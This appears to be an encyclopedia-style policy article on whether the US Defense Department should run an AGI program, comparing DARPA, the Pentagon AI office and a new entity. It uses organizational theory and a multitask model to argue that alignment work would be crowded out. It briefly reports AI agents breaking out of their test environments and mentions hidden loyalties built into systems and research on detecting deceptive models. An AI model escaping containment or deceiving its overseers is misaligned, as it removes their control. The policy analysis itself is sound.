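# The Defense Department as the home of a US AGI program

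## What a Pentagon AGI program would be

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. As of December 2026, no US agency publicly runs a program to build it. The most capable general-purpose models come from frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and the federal government is mostly a customer of those firms. Several proposals would give the government an AGI program of its own, and the Defense Department is a leading candidate to own it. (The department, or Pentagon, has used the name Department of War since an executive order of 2025; its statutory name is unchanged.)

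A program inherits its parent organization's contracting rules, testing offices and security habits, along with superiors who have needs of their own. For AGI, the most serious worry is that those superiors would want a more capable system so badly, and so soon, that safety work would suffer.

### AGI and alignment work

Definitions of AGI vary, and a program's managers need one to tell when it has finished. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, chose a demanding definition in 2024, under which AGI would equal or better humans in all cognitive domains and "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task," as reported by MeriTalk, a government technology outlet. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, defined AGI by its effect on AI research, as a system that can compress a decade of human progress on algorithms into less than a year.

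*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, a 2025 report on a forecasting workshop, replaced the term "AGI" with a narrower one, "AIR-10". An AIR-10 system makes leading research teams progress ten times faster on algorithms and new model designs. In principle, one could test for this by randomly assigning teams to work either for ten weeks without any AI built after 2022 or for one week with the new system. Blinded judges would then rate the results. A system could pass that test and still do badly at many jobs that the Commission's definition covers. A program aimed at AIR-10 might therefore declare success before its system met that definition, just as its own research began to move faster than its overseers were used to.

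Alignment work is research and engineering meant to make an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and legitimate overseers intend, including in untested situations. Capability work makes the system able to do more. Information security, a separate task, keeps outsiders from stealing the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The stakes of alignment work are already visible in existing systems. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, reported that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating two frontier companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, along with METR, a non-profit research group, because during tests AI agents had broken out of the environments meant to contain them. If rising demand for capability reduced the money, staff, computing power or time available for alignment, economists would call it crowding out.

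### What makes a project government-led

The workshop report defines a project as government-led if the government both decides whether and when to start and stop developing the model and acquires the final model, which lets it decide how, or whether, to deploy it. Formal authority over starting and stopping satisfies the first condition, so officials need not choose the training data or run the computers. The contractor may keep a copy of the model, provided the government can use its own copy as it sees fit. "Government" means any federal agency or group of agencies, Congress or the president, so a Pentagon program is only one kind of government-led project.

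Two hypothetical cases in the report fall just short of being government-led. In one, the White House receives daily reports on a company's training run and can force a halt, but never acquires the model. In the other, a law requires companies to hand over a copy of any model with certain militarily important traits, but officials have no part in training it. A combination of the two could meet the definition, so Congress could create a government-led project through two oversight laws without anyone founding a program.

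Public discussion tends to run together four arrangements that the test helps to separate.

In a buying program, the Pentagon pays for access to a model that a company has already trained. One example is GenAI.mil, which UA.News' *Pentagon renames AI office the Superintelligence Office* described as a platform that gives service members commercial generative models.

Adapting a model means that government staff or contractors train a finished model further on military data, or build software around it. Even a great deal of this engineering may not make the project government-led, because the workshop report classifies a system by its most critical component, which is currently the large general-purpose model underneath.

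The Pentagon could direct a company's training run. Company researchers would do the work on company computers, while officials would decide whether to start or stop it. The workshop report lists several routes to this: a consortium of laboratories, a single contractor, nationalization of a company partway through, or legal compulsion. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a similar arrangement, a partnership in which the government controls the leading developer's main training and deployment decisions.

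*Training in a government facility.* A federal laboratory builds the model directly.

Only the last two can pass the test, and directing a company passes only if the government also takes possession of the model. The distinction matters for alignment because when the Pentagon buys a model, the company has already decided how much alignment work to do and when the model was ready. In a directed or government-run project, alignment researchers who wanted to halt training would have to persuade a defense official. Most of the Pentagon's work with frontier AI so far has been buying and adapting models, which is better evidence about a contractor-run project than about a federal laboratory.

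Ordinary oversight gives the government much less control over AI than ownership would. For example, Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, directs agencies to harden federal systems against AI-enabled risks and to work with industry on AI security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order also requests a month of access to companies' advanced models before publication, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, as Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported. Early access lets officials examine a model, but it doesn't let them use the model as they wish or decide whether to train it.

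### The proposals

The best-known proposal came from the Commission. The first of the 32 recommendations in its November 2024 annual report was that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The Army ran the original Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb during World War II. The Commission asked Congress to give the executive branch multiyear contracting authority, with funding for leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also wanted the defense secretary to give items the project needed a "DX" rating, the highest priority under the federal system for putting some government orders ahead of a supplier's other orders.

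That is a narrower role than the phrase "Manhattan Project" suggests. The secretary would help the project get scarce goods rather than run it, and the recommendation did not name an agency to own it. On the two-part test, the Commission clearly wanted the government to acquire AGI but left open who would decide when training starts and stops. A program built on its outline could become a directed consortium or an unusually large purchase.

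In *Situational Awareness*, his 2024 essay series, Aschenbrenner predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028, as quoted in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*. The absence of a project in late 2026 does not refute his forecast, since 2027 has not begun. The workshop's participants were more doubtful, and on average thought it less likely than not that a government-led project would build the first AIR-10 system. A consortium with light federal direction might also count as "some form" of government project while failing the stricter test.

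Public ownership of AI companies is still disputed. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, called AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Adam Thierer argued the opposite in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), saying that demands for political control follow every major technological revolution. Neither position settles which agency would own the companies if the government took them over.

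### The case for the Pentagon and the case against

The first argument for the Pentagon is money, since frontier training is expensive and the department receives more in annual appropriations than any other. It also has long experience guarding secrets, which matters because a rival who stole the weights would have the finished model without paying to develop it. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on centralizing AGI development, grants that a single project close to the government would probably have more to spend on security and access to the government's best protection. A third argument is experience with large projects. The workshop report examined 35 past US innovations and found that the government led 78 percent of the megaprojects among them, though that figure covers the whole government and not the Pentagon alone. The arguments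 from money and security are weaker as a case for ownership, because Washington could fund private projects, or provide or mandate strong security for several of them, without owning any.

Critics can raise three objections to housing the program in the Pentagon. The first is mission pressure, meaning that commanders' immediate needs influence what engineers work on and when they deliver. Alignment work is easy to postpone under that pressure, since much of its value lies in situations that have not come up yet. The second is a culture of secrecy, which protects the weights but also keeps out independent researchers who might catch a flaw. The third is concentration of power. Forethought argues that a single project would leave fewer outsiders with the expertise and incentive to expose malpractice, and would make it easier for someone to build hidden loyalties into a system. Checks and balances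 could help, but they would depend on policy rather than competition, and a government can reverse its own policy.

Forethought tentatively judges centralization to be "probably net bad", with heavy uncertainty. Its argument is about a single project that replaces all other Western ones, whichever agency runs it. A Pentagon program that worked alongside the companies would concentrate power less, but it would also add a competitor to the race instead of ending it. Forethought also argues that if the government founds a project to beat China, slowing down at a dangerous moment becomes politically harder, even with a comfortable lead. That concern applies to either design, and the Commission's recommendation does use the word "racing".

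### Where things stand in December 2026

The federal government has changed its AI vocabulary faster than its AI programs. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order, published by the White House as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), that requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". The order's full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives "SI" the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in existing law. That law covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set, according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. The order's term therefore includes even a modest forecasting program, whereas researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses humans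 in every domain.

So the new name marks no technical milestone. Terrill (2026) noted in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts find it more aspirational than accurate. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a new definition for Congress to enact, and a later definition could be more meaningful. Until Congress or the president adopts one, a document that mentions a "super intelligence" program may only be describing a chatbot. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reported that the Pentagon's AI office took the new name on 13 November and kept its existing programs.

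The White House also has a Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and its job is to coordinate federal efforts, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Stan wrote that it had no statutory authority or budget at its launch. It has 120 days to report on AI risks, standards for advanced models and related matters, and its reported charter raises the question of whether laboratories should have a legal duty to disclose security breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. A body like this could recommend a government AGI program but could not train a model.

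Other federal efforts with similar names are no closer to being a Pentagon AGI program. The Justice Department's task force, the subject of the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), coordinates law enforcement. The Genesis Mission is closer to a government AI program because it brings together the national laboratories' data and supercomputers, but it belongs to the Energy Department and is meant for scientific research, as ExecutiveGov's *Trump Signs EO Establishing Genesis Mission to Bolster AI Use* explained.

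The administration's stated preference is instead to work with AI companies. When it unveiled the renaming order and a voluntary industry accord, the vice president praised that approach over regulating the companies, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, described US strategy as mostly "acceleration", a label from the policy institute RAND for relying on markets and competition to produce safety as a by-product. Clark co-founded Anthropic and is not a neutral observer, but his description fits the official one. By late November, the government had taken no public step toward running its own program. The public record is incomplete, however. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported that experts were urging the Pentagon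 to share more about its renamed AI office, as the office had done under its old name.

No experiment has compared agencies as owners of an AGI program, and none is likely to, so the evidence is indirect. Laws and official documents establish what each possible home inside the Pentagon is allowed to do, but not how it would behave under pressure. Theories of organizations can help predict that behavior, and those predictions can be compared with earlier military technology programs, though the technologies were unlike AI. Audits and testing practice show how the Pentagon now handles ordinary software and weapons. Its dealings with frontier AI companies since 2025 involve the right technology, but in them the Pentagon is a buyer rather than an owner. Budgets show where research money goes, though their labels seldom separate alignment from capability. Forecasters and experts can address the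 question of ownership directly, but they have no finished AGI program to check their judgment against.

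## Three possible homes inside the Pentagon, as law and official documents describe them

An AGI program inside the Defense Department could go to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays outside teams to do high-risk research, to the Pentagon's AI office, which supplies the armed forces with AI tools, or to a new organization. DARPA and the AI office both report to Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, so choosing between them would change the program's staff, contracts and customers but not the official who oversees it.

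| | DARPA | The AI office | A new defense entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Department directive, plus special hiring and contracting powers in statute | Statutory duties to coordinate the department's AI work, plus department policy | A secretary's memo to begin with; statute for lasting money and exemptions |
| Reporting line | Under secretary for research and engineering | The same under secretary, since August 2025 | Open; probably the secretary or deputy secretary |
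| Budget scale | Roughly $4 billion a year, over some 250 programs | Large software orders, including one of $821 million in 2026 | Whatever Congress appropriates |
| In-house technical staff | Nearly 100 program managers; the researchers work for outside teams | Data, software and product staff, with reported vacancies at the top | None at first |
| Control of computing power | Little; outside teams supply most of it | Mostly commercial models and cloud services | Would need its own, or a binding claim on a company's |
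| Time horizon | Three to five years per program | Months to about a year for its showcase projects | A decade or more, if Congress keeps paying |
| Customer | A military service that may adopt the result later | Commanders and staff who use the tools now | Depends on its charter |

### DARPA

The Eisenhower administration created DARPA, then called ARPA, in 1958, a few months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Its job was to prevent another technological surprise. The agency has about 220 government employees and no laboratories. Companies, universities and federal research centers, which DARPA calls performers, do the work.

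Program managers usually come from industry, academia or the military and stay three to five years. To start a program, a manager answers questions written by George Heilmeier, DARPA's director in the mid-1970s. They cover what the program would achieve, how people do it today, what is new in the approach, who would care, what it would cost, and which midterm and final tests would show success. If the agency's leaders approve, DARPA announces the problem, teams submit proposals and the manager picks several. The teams work in phases, usually with a measured target at the end of each, and DARPA can drop teams that miss the target.

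Congress has made this easier by letting DARPA hire experts for limited terms outside normal civil-service procedure and use other transaction agreements, which are flexible contracts exempt from most federal procurement rules. When a program ends, DARPA tries to hand the result to a military service, another agency or a company. For example, it transferred the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, to the Defense Communications Agency in 1975.

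This process suits starting new lines of research, including alignment research. A manager could give several universities and companies three years to develop ways of detecting when a model deceives its users. A separate team could build models designed to fool each method, and DARPA would continue funding only the methods that still worked. DARPA's main advantage as a home for alignment work is this freedom from mission pressure, since nobody in the armed forces would need to have asked for the result.

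Running one large training effort for years is a different job. A frontier model comes out of a long series of training runs in which the same people learn which data degrade the model, which hardware faults spoil a run, and which methods stop working at a larger scale. Much of that knowledge is never written down. A DARPA manager who started such an effort would probably leave before it finished, and the performers would keep most of what they had learned. DARPA's budget averages about $16 million per program per year, and a frontier training effort could consume the agency's entire budget. Competition among performers would also become a handicap, because it would scatter computing power that a large training run needs in one place.

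DARPA's control over a performer is limited too. The agency can stop paying, but a company with other investors could keep training with its own money and would still hold the weights. An ordinary DARPA program would therefore fail the two-part test for a government-led project, unless its agreements gave officials the power to halt training and a copy of the model. The handover also creates a risk for alignment, because a service that adopted the model might not get the researchers who knew its faults and would have no obligation to keep paying for their work.

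Congress could give DARPA a much larger budget and its managers longer appointments. Those changes would make the agency better at running a long project but worse at what it does now, because turnover among managers keeps new ideas coming in. A more natural role for DARPA would be to fund several training and alignment methods for a few years and pass the best of them to a permanent organization.

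### The AI office

The AI office has changed its name, its chief and its place in the hierarchy within five years. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defense secretary, ordered its creation in December 2021 as the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). It absorbed several existing offices, including the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and the Defense Digital Service, and became fully operational in 2022, as MeriTalk reported. It began as a principal staff office that reported directly to the department's top leadership.

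In August 2025 the department moved the office down a level, under the under secretary for research and engineering. A defense official told MeriTalk that the move would not create "additional review layers" and would leave the office's legal duties unchanged. The office became the Super Intelligence Office (SIO) on 13 November 2026.

Through all of this, the office's job has been to give users AI tools. On its website before the renaming, the CDAO described its mission as accelerating the adoption of data, analytics and AI "from the boardroom to the battlefield". It said it would do this by taking advanced AI from the private sector, adapting it for defense and accepting calculated risks to deliver quickly. None of that requires training a frontier model. In the November announcement, the office's chief, Cameron Stanley, spoke of harnessing "sovereign Super Intelligence", which might suggest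 a model the government owns. But the office's programs did not change, so the phrase is weak evidence of a plan to build one.

The office's main programs, the Maven Smart System and the War Data Platform, fit its mission. Maven, built by Palantir, combines intelligence and helps commanders follow and direct a battle. According to Vincent, department leaders have ordered the office to make Maven a program of record, which would give it a settled place in the budget. The War Data Platform connects the department's data. ExecutiveGov reported that in July 2026 the department gave Accenture Federal Services an $821 million order to integrate the platform.

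GenAI.mil, the platform for commercial chatbots, has spread fastest. Stanley said in September that up to 2 million people were using it each week, compared with perhaps 80,000 AI users in the whole department before its launch, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. Those are the office's own figures, and they are better evidence of how many people use the platform than of how useful it is. When the platform passed 1 million users earlier in the year, the office counted nearly 40 million prompts, or about 40 per person.

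The office works close to the military units that use its technology. *Pentagon Establishes Task Force to Accelerate GenAI.mil Adoption* (Collins, 2026) reported that in May 2026 the office set up a task force, led by two captains, to place technical experts inside operational units for a 180-day trial. The office says another project, Swarm Forge, took new drone capabilities from development to trained operators in 90 days. It also aims to deploy AI agents for targeting within the first year of Agent Network, its project with the military's Indo-Pacific Command.

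Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also emphasized speed when he announced Stanley's appointment in January 2026. He told the office to define "deployment velocity metrics" within 30 days and report on them at least monthly, according to the War Department. He also listed test and evaluation among the barriers the department would now treat as operational risks. A "barrier removal SWAT team" in the under secretary's office can waive any requirement not set by statute.

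These arrangements make sense for an existing chatbot that thousands of people want, but they would put strong mission pressure on an AGI program. An alignment researcher who wanted three more months to investigate a strange result would work for managers whose monthly numbers got worse with every delay. Stanley has also said publicly that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach" to AI. He was rejecting a national slowdown, so the remark does not show whether he would pause a training run if his own staff found a dangerous fault.

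The office would have some advantages as an owner. It knows the users and works with the frontier companies every week. It already has principal responsibility for AI development and deployment across the department, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. The office also has a division for responsible AI, the department's term for its approach to making AI safe, trustworthy and lawful.

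However, the division had filled only three of its ten authorized posts as of February 2026, and officials told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was restructuring, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Responsible AI overlaps only partly with alignment, so even a full staff of ten might include nobody able to judge a frontier training run.

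Turnover is also a problem at the top. Stanley is the fourth permanent chief since mid-2022, and his predecessor, Douglas Matty, left for the Golden Dome missile defense program. MeriTalk described a wave of departures among senior leaders and technical staff from the start of the second Trump administration.

After the renaming, outsiders found it harder to learn who ran what. By late November the leadership page on the office's website listed only Stanley and his principal deputy, Andy Mapes, though earlier versions had named other officials. Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who directed Maven. An anonymous source told Vincent that its director, appointed in August, had left and that several other senior posts were empty. Vincent's report of the vacancies relies on that one source, but anyone could check the changes to the website. Savan Kong, a former chief experience officer of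 the department, told her that reorganizing is normal but that "who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail". Withholding this information would be more serious for an AGI program, because Congress and outside researchers would need to know which official could stop a training run.

### A new entity

The defense secretary can do much of the work of founding an organization on the secretary's own authority. Title 10 of the US Code, which governs the armed forces, gives the secretary authority, direction and control over the whole department. The secretary can delegate duties, rearrange offices and set up an agency to provide a service that several military departments need. Often a memo is enough. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center began with one from the deputy secretary in 2018, and in September 2026 Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare, according to KJZZ's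 *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). A secretary who wanted an AGI office could name a director, assign staff and place the office directly under the deputy secretary within weeks.

Congress would decide how large an AGI program in the department became. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and fields drones, had $225 million in fiscal 2026. The department requested about $55 billion for it in fiscal 2027, more than 240 times as much, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. Senate appropriators included an additional $3 billion for the group in their bill, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The department's leaders can therefore quickly make a young organization a priority in their budget request, but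 lawmakers may offer only a small part of the money.

The administration's fiscal 2027 request included $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. If Congress approved the money and the department spent it on training clusters, the Pentagon might for the first time have enough hardware to support its own frontier program. However, the request does not imply an AGI project, because most military uses of AI also need data centers.

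The administration sought the money through budget reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. After the November elections, Democrats are set to take control of both chambers by wide margins, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Unless the outgoing Congress acts first, the request will probably need Democratic support.

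A memo also cannot override a statute. With limited exceptions, title 10 bars the secretary from transferring or abolishing duties that a law assigns to a particular official, so the AI office would keep its statutory role alongside any new organization until Congress changed the law. Congress would also have to act if the founders wanted a special pay scale, research money that stayed available for longer than the usual two years, or a director whom the president could not easily dismiss.

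The department might prefer a federally funded research and development center, a privately run laboratory that works mainly for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Such a center can pay more than the civil service and keep a team together for decades, which DARPA's structure prevents. Annual defense spending acts have long barred the Pentagon from founding new centers, so Congress would have to lift the ban or let an existing center take on the work.

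The founders would probably seek exemptions from ordinary practice in several areas:

- *Hiring.* Civil-service salaries are far below what frontier companies pay.
- *Contracts and money.* The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission has already recommended multiyear contracting authority. Broad use of other transaction agreements would be a natural addition.
- *Requirements.* A military program normally starts from a need that the services have agreed on, and no service has a settled need for AGI.
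- *Secrecy.* A special access program, the department's tightest form of classification, would limit knowledge of the work to a short list of people.
- *Outside testing and reporting.* Managers would argue that a research project is not a weapon and should not go through reviews designed for one.

Exemptions for hiring and money could help alignment work as much as capability work, since both need scarce researchers and steady funding. The last two exemptions are more dangerous, because they would remove the people most likely to notice that a program was neglecting alignment. Part of this gap in oversight already exists in law. Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 defense act, which orders assessments of the department's major AI systems, excludes systems that are used only for research and have not been deployed.

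Safeguards based only on department policy would also be fragile, because the secretary can change policy and the SWAT team can waive it. The responsible AI principles are an example. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, told KJZZ. If Congress wanted an AGI program to keep a fixed share of its computing power for alignment, or to stop training when an independent reviewer objected, writing those rules into the law that funded the program would be safer.

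Congress can also abolish what it creates. The House's fiscal 2027 defense bill would abolish the Space Development Agency and the Space Rapid Capabilities Office, two semi-independent units with special acquisition powers, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Congress could do the same to an AGI entity in the middle of a training effort. Its managers would know this, which might push them to show impressive capabilities early, when a new organization most needs supporters in Congress.

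### What Congress has asked for

Congress has told the Pentagon to plan for AGI. It has not ordered anyone to build it.

Senator Mike Rounds introduced the first of these measures, *S. 2604* (2025), to create an AGI steering committee of senior Pentagon officials. The bill defined AGI as systems with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence "across most cognitive tasks", an easier standard than the Commission's. It called for an AGI adoption strategy that could include purchase commitments, loans and loan guarantees. A government uses such tools to help companies build what it intends to buy, so the bill pointed toward a buying program more than a government laboratory.

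A revised version became law in December 2025 as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy law. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) requires the secretary to establish an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair the committee, which must meet at least once every three months. By 31 January 2027, the deputy secretary must send Congress a report on the committee's findings and publish the unclassified part. The committee ends on 31 December 2027.

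It must write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing systems more advanced than any that exist, including ones that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". It must forecast which technologies could lead to such systems, study what adversaries are doing and estimate the money, people and infrastructure the department would need. It must also develop guardrails that preserve human decision-making and assess whether humans could override an advanced system.

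Section 1535 does not include the loans and purchase commitments. It uses the term AGI without defining it, so the committee can decide what it is preparing for. The text never mentions alignment, although it does mention guardrails and human override, which partly overlap with it. The law names as members the vice chiefs of the services, four under secretaries and the head of the AI office, but not DARPA's director or the director of operational testing. The secretary may add others, but without additions, the members responsible for present military needs would outnumber those with a professional reason to find faults.

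It is unclear whether the committee has ever met. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the act's AI provisions, reports finding no public material by 30 June to show that the department had established it. Nothing published since then appears to show whether it has. The law did not require the department to announce the committee or its meetings, so the lack of public material is weak evidence that the committee does not exist or has not met. In March, Senator Jim Banks had asked Hegseth for a staff briefing within 60 days, in a letter published in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). Most of his suggested questions were about China, but one was whether AI systems might become good enough at AI research to improve themselves rapidly.

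Basumallik and colleagues also pointed out that the committee has no staff or budget, and that its busy members may pass the work to subordinates who lack the rank to settle disputes. The Pentagon's recent record supports the worry. Its Responsible AI Working Council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because the staff who organized it had other priorities, according to Military Times. A more senior committee might attract more attention, or its members might have even less time.

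Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina made a more ambitious proposal in June 2026. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would create an AGI Preparedness Initiative led by the head of the AI office. The initiative would define tiers of AGI, run wargames on possible crises, plan the government's response and work out how to protect model weights from foreign spies. The amendment's definition of AGI is closer to a list of dangerous abilities than to a general measure of intelligence. It covers systems that match or exceed human experts in a wide variety of domains, including cyber offense, persuasion and self-improvement.

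One item would require the AI office to assess the value of "a centralized, highly secure, Department-led project" to develop AGI, including its chain of command, size, location, staff and security. This is the closest any of these texts comes to creating a Pentagon AGI program, but it only calls for a study. The office's own interests could influence the result, since it might hope to run the project or fear losing it to a rival.

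The amendment is also unusually detailed about staffing. At least half of the initiative's technical staff would need graduate training in AI or a related field, or equivalent experience. The AI office would write minimum qualifications that covered safety and alignment research, send staff to leading laboratories for at least 90 days, and tell Congress each year how many posts it had filled. Most of the office's responsible AI posts are empty, so that yearly count might be the amendment's most useful provision. The amendment would not reserve any money or computing power for alignment.

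It is unclear whether the House adopted the amendment. The House passed its bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. News accounts of the bill's technology provisions mention a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, but not the AGI initiative. Those accounts are short summaries of a very long bill, so the House may still have adopted the amendment.

The fiscal 2027 act had no final text by mid-November. A Senate vote to begin debate had failed in July, 50 to 46, and the two chambers still had to agree on a compromise. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reported that Senator Tim Kaine, a member of the Armed Services Committee, expected the act and the defense spending bill to "get resolved at the same time". The committee drafts that Basumallik and colleagues reviewed dealt with autonomous weapons, AI agents and competition among AI suppliers. Even if negotiators add the AGI initiative,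 its first report would come up to 180 days after enactment, well after the steering committee's January deadline.

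## What theories of organizations predict about capability and alignment work

These laws and charters don't determine how the staff of a Pentagon AGI program would divide their effort between making the system more capable and making it reliable. Three theories of organizations support the claim that a department built for combat would neglect alignment work, whether because of its culture, the interests of its senior ranks, or the rewards its staff receive.

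### Culture and essence

In *Bureaucracy*, the political scientist James Q. Wilson (1989) argued that each agency forms a culture around its critical tasks, the jobs that front-line staff must do well for the agency to succeed. People who share a culture need less supervision and often do the main job very well. Other jobs get less energy and money, even when the law requires them and nobody in the agency objects. No official has to decide to neglect these jobs. Ambitious people avoid them because they seldom lead to promotion, and managers give them whatever time is left over.

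The critical task of the armed forces is fighting, and the critical task of the Pentagon's AI office is getting tools to users quickly. Alignment researchers would be outsiders in both cultures. They would fit in more easily at DARPA, where the critical task is starting risky research. A new entity would have no culture at first, so its early hires and first deadlines would have unusual influence on the culture it developed.

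Wilson also compared agencies by what their managers can observe. The commanders of a peacetime army can watch soldiers train and maintain equipment, but they cannot observe whether the army would win a war. So they check that people follow approved procedures. Managers of alignment work have the same problem, because they can confirm that a team ran every required test but cannot observe how the model would behave in situations nobody has tested. A military program might therefore complete all its alignment paperwork on time but learn little about the model.

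The same theory gives some reason for optimism. Wilson thought that public agencies generally worried too much about breaking rules and too little about results. *Unraveling Red Tape*, a review of the book, quotes his complaint that society had emphasized "rules and constraints to the neglect of task and mission". *Wilson on Bureaucracy* (2013), a blogger's review, quotes his example of school staff, who could damage their careers by assigning a controversial textbook or being rude to a parent but were less likely to get into trouble for poor results in the classroom. If he was right, a legal ban on deploying a model before an independent review might work better than a general instruction to take alignment seriously, because violations of the ban would be easy to see. The blogger guessed, however, that police and teachers had since come under more pressure to show results. Hegseth's monthly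 reports on deployment speed put the AI office under similar pressure.

*Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy*, by Morton Halperin and Priscilla Clapp, defines an organization's essence as its dominant group's view of what its missions and capabilities should be. A military service fights hardest for the money and weapons that belong to its essence. It is often indifferent to its other functions, and it may resist one that threatens to take resources from the essence. In the 1950s, for example, many Air Force leaders were bomber pilots, and the service was slow to embrace ballistic missiles. By this reasoning, a service would be indifferent to alignment work that only cost a little money, but it would organize to oppose an alignment office that could delay a system it badly wanted.

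A military service can take on unfamiliar work if the work's advocates find support outside the service. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Selling a Strategy* uses the Navy's Polaris missile submarines as its example. It advises advocates of a new capability to present it as an innovation, win over political leaders and protect its funding from political shifts. Alignment research would be harder to sell than a powerful new weapon like Polaris because it would often give a service reasons to wait.

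Halperin's theory probably applies better to the services than to an AGI program's own staff. Roman observed in *Strategic Bombers Missile Horizon, 1957–1963* that scholars who use such ideas usually depict military organizations as mature and almost immune to outside control, with a strong identity and rigid procedures. That description fits the Navy much better than the AI office, which is young and has often been reorganized.

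### Measured and unmeasured work

Even staff who believed in alignment might gradually work on it less. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. Rewards then affect what people work on as well as how hard they work. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. Some may cheat, as a South Carolina teacher did when she gave her classes answers to a statewide test.

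Capability work has benchmark scores, delivery dates and user counts, but alignment work has few comparable measures because nobody can count the failures it prevents. Promotions, budgets and praise can direct the attention of military officers and civil servants toward work that is easy to measure, as commissions would.

A simplified version of the model shows how this could happen. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are arbitrary. Let c be a team's effort on capability and a its effort on alignment. The team earns α for each unit of capability effort and β for each unit of alignment effort. The cost of its effort is

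½(c² + a² + 2γca).

Because of the squared terms, each extra unit of effort on a task is harder than the last. The number γ, which lies between −1 and 1, describes how the tasks interact. Work on one task makes the other harder if γ is positive, as when the same tired people do both, and easier if γ is negative.

The team chooses c and a to maximize its reward minus its cost. At the best choice, a little more effort on either task earns exactly what it costs, so α = c + γa and β = a + γc. Solving these equations gives

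a = (β − γα)/(1 − γ²) and c = (α − γβ)/(1 − γ²).

If either formula gives a negative number, the team does none of that work.

| Situation | γ | α | β | Capability effort | Alignment effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tasks do not interact | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The tasks compete | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| The tasks compete, with a smaller capability reward | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
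| The tasks help each other | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.33 |

When the tasks compete and α, the reward for capability work, is 1, the team does no alignment work even though the program rewards it. The team already puts one unit of effort into capability, which raises the burden of starting alignment work to 0.5, equal to the reward for it. Cutting α to 0.6 raises alignment effort to 0.27 while the reward for alignment stays the same.

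A rise in demand for capability is enough to crowd out alignment work, even if nobody turns against alignment or cuts its reward. To keep alignment effort steady, the program has to raise β, the reward for alignment, by γ times any increase in α, the reward for capability. If γ is 0.5, the alignment reward has to rise by half as much as the capability reward.

In a real program, capability and alignment work would compete for people, chips and time. Suppose a commander asks for a new function by autumn. The researchers who know the model best move to that work, and the computing cluster goes to the next training run instead of experiments on the current model. Safety evaluation comes late in the schedule, so it loses days whenever an earlier step overruns. An alignment team could keep its whole budget and still get much less done, which is a reason not to judge a program by its budget shares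 alone.

Holmstrom and Milgrom went on to ask how strongly an employer should reward the measurable task when it cannot measure the other. With the costs used here, their answer becomes

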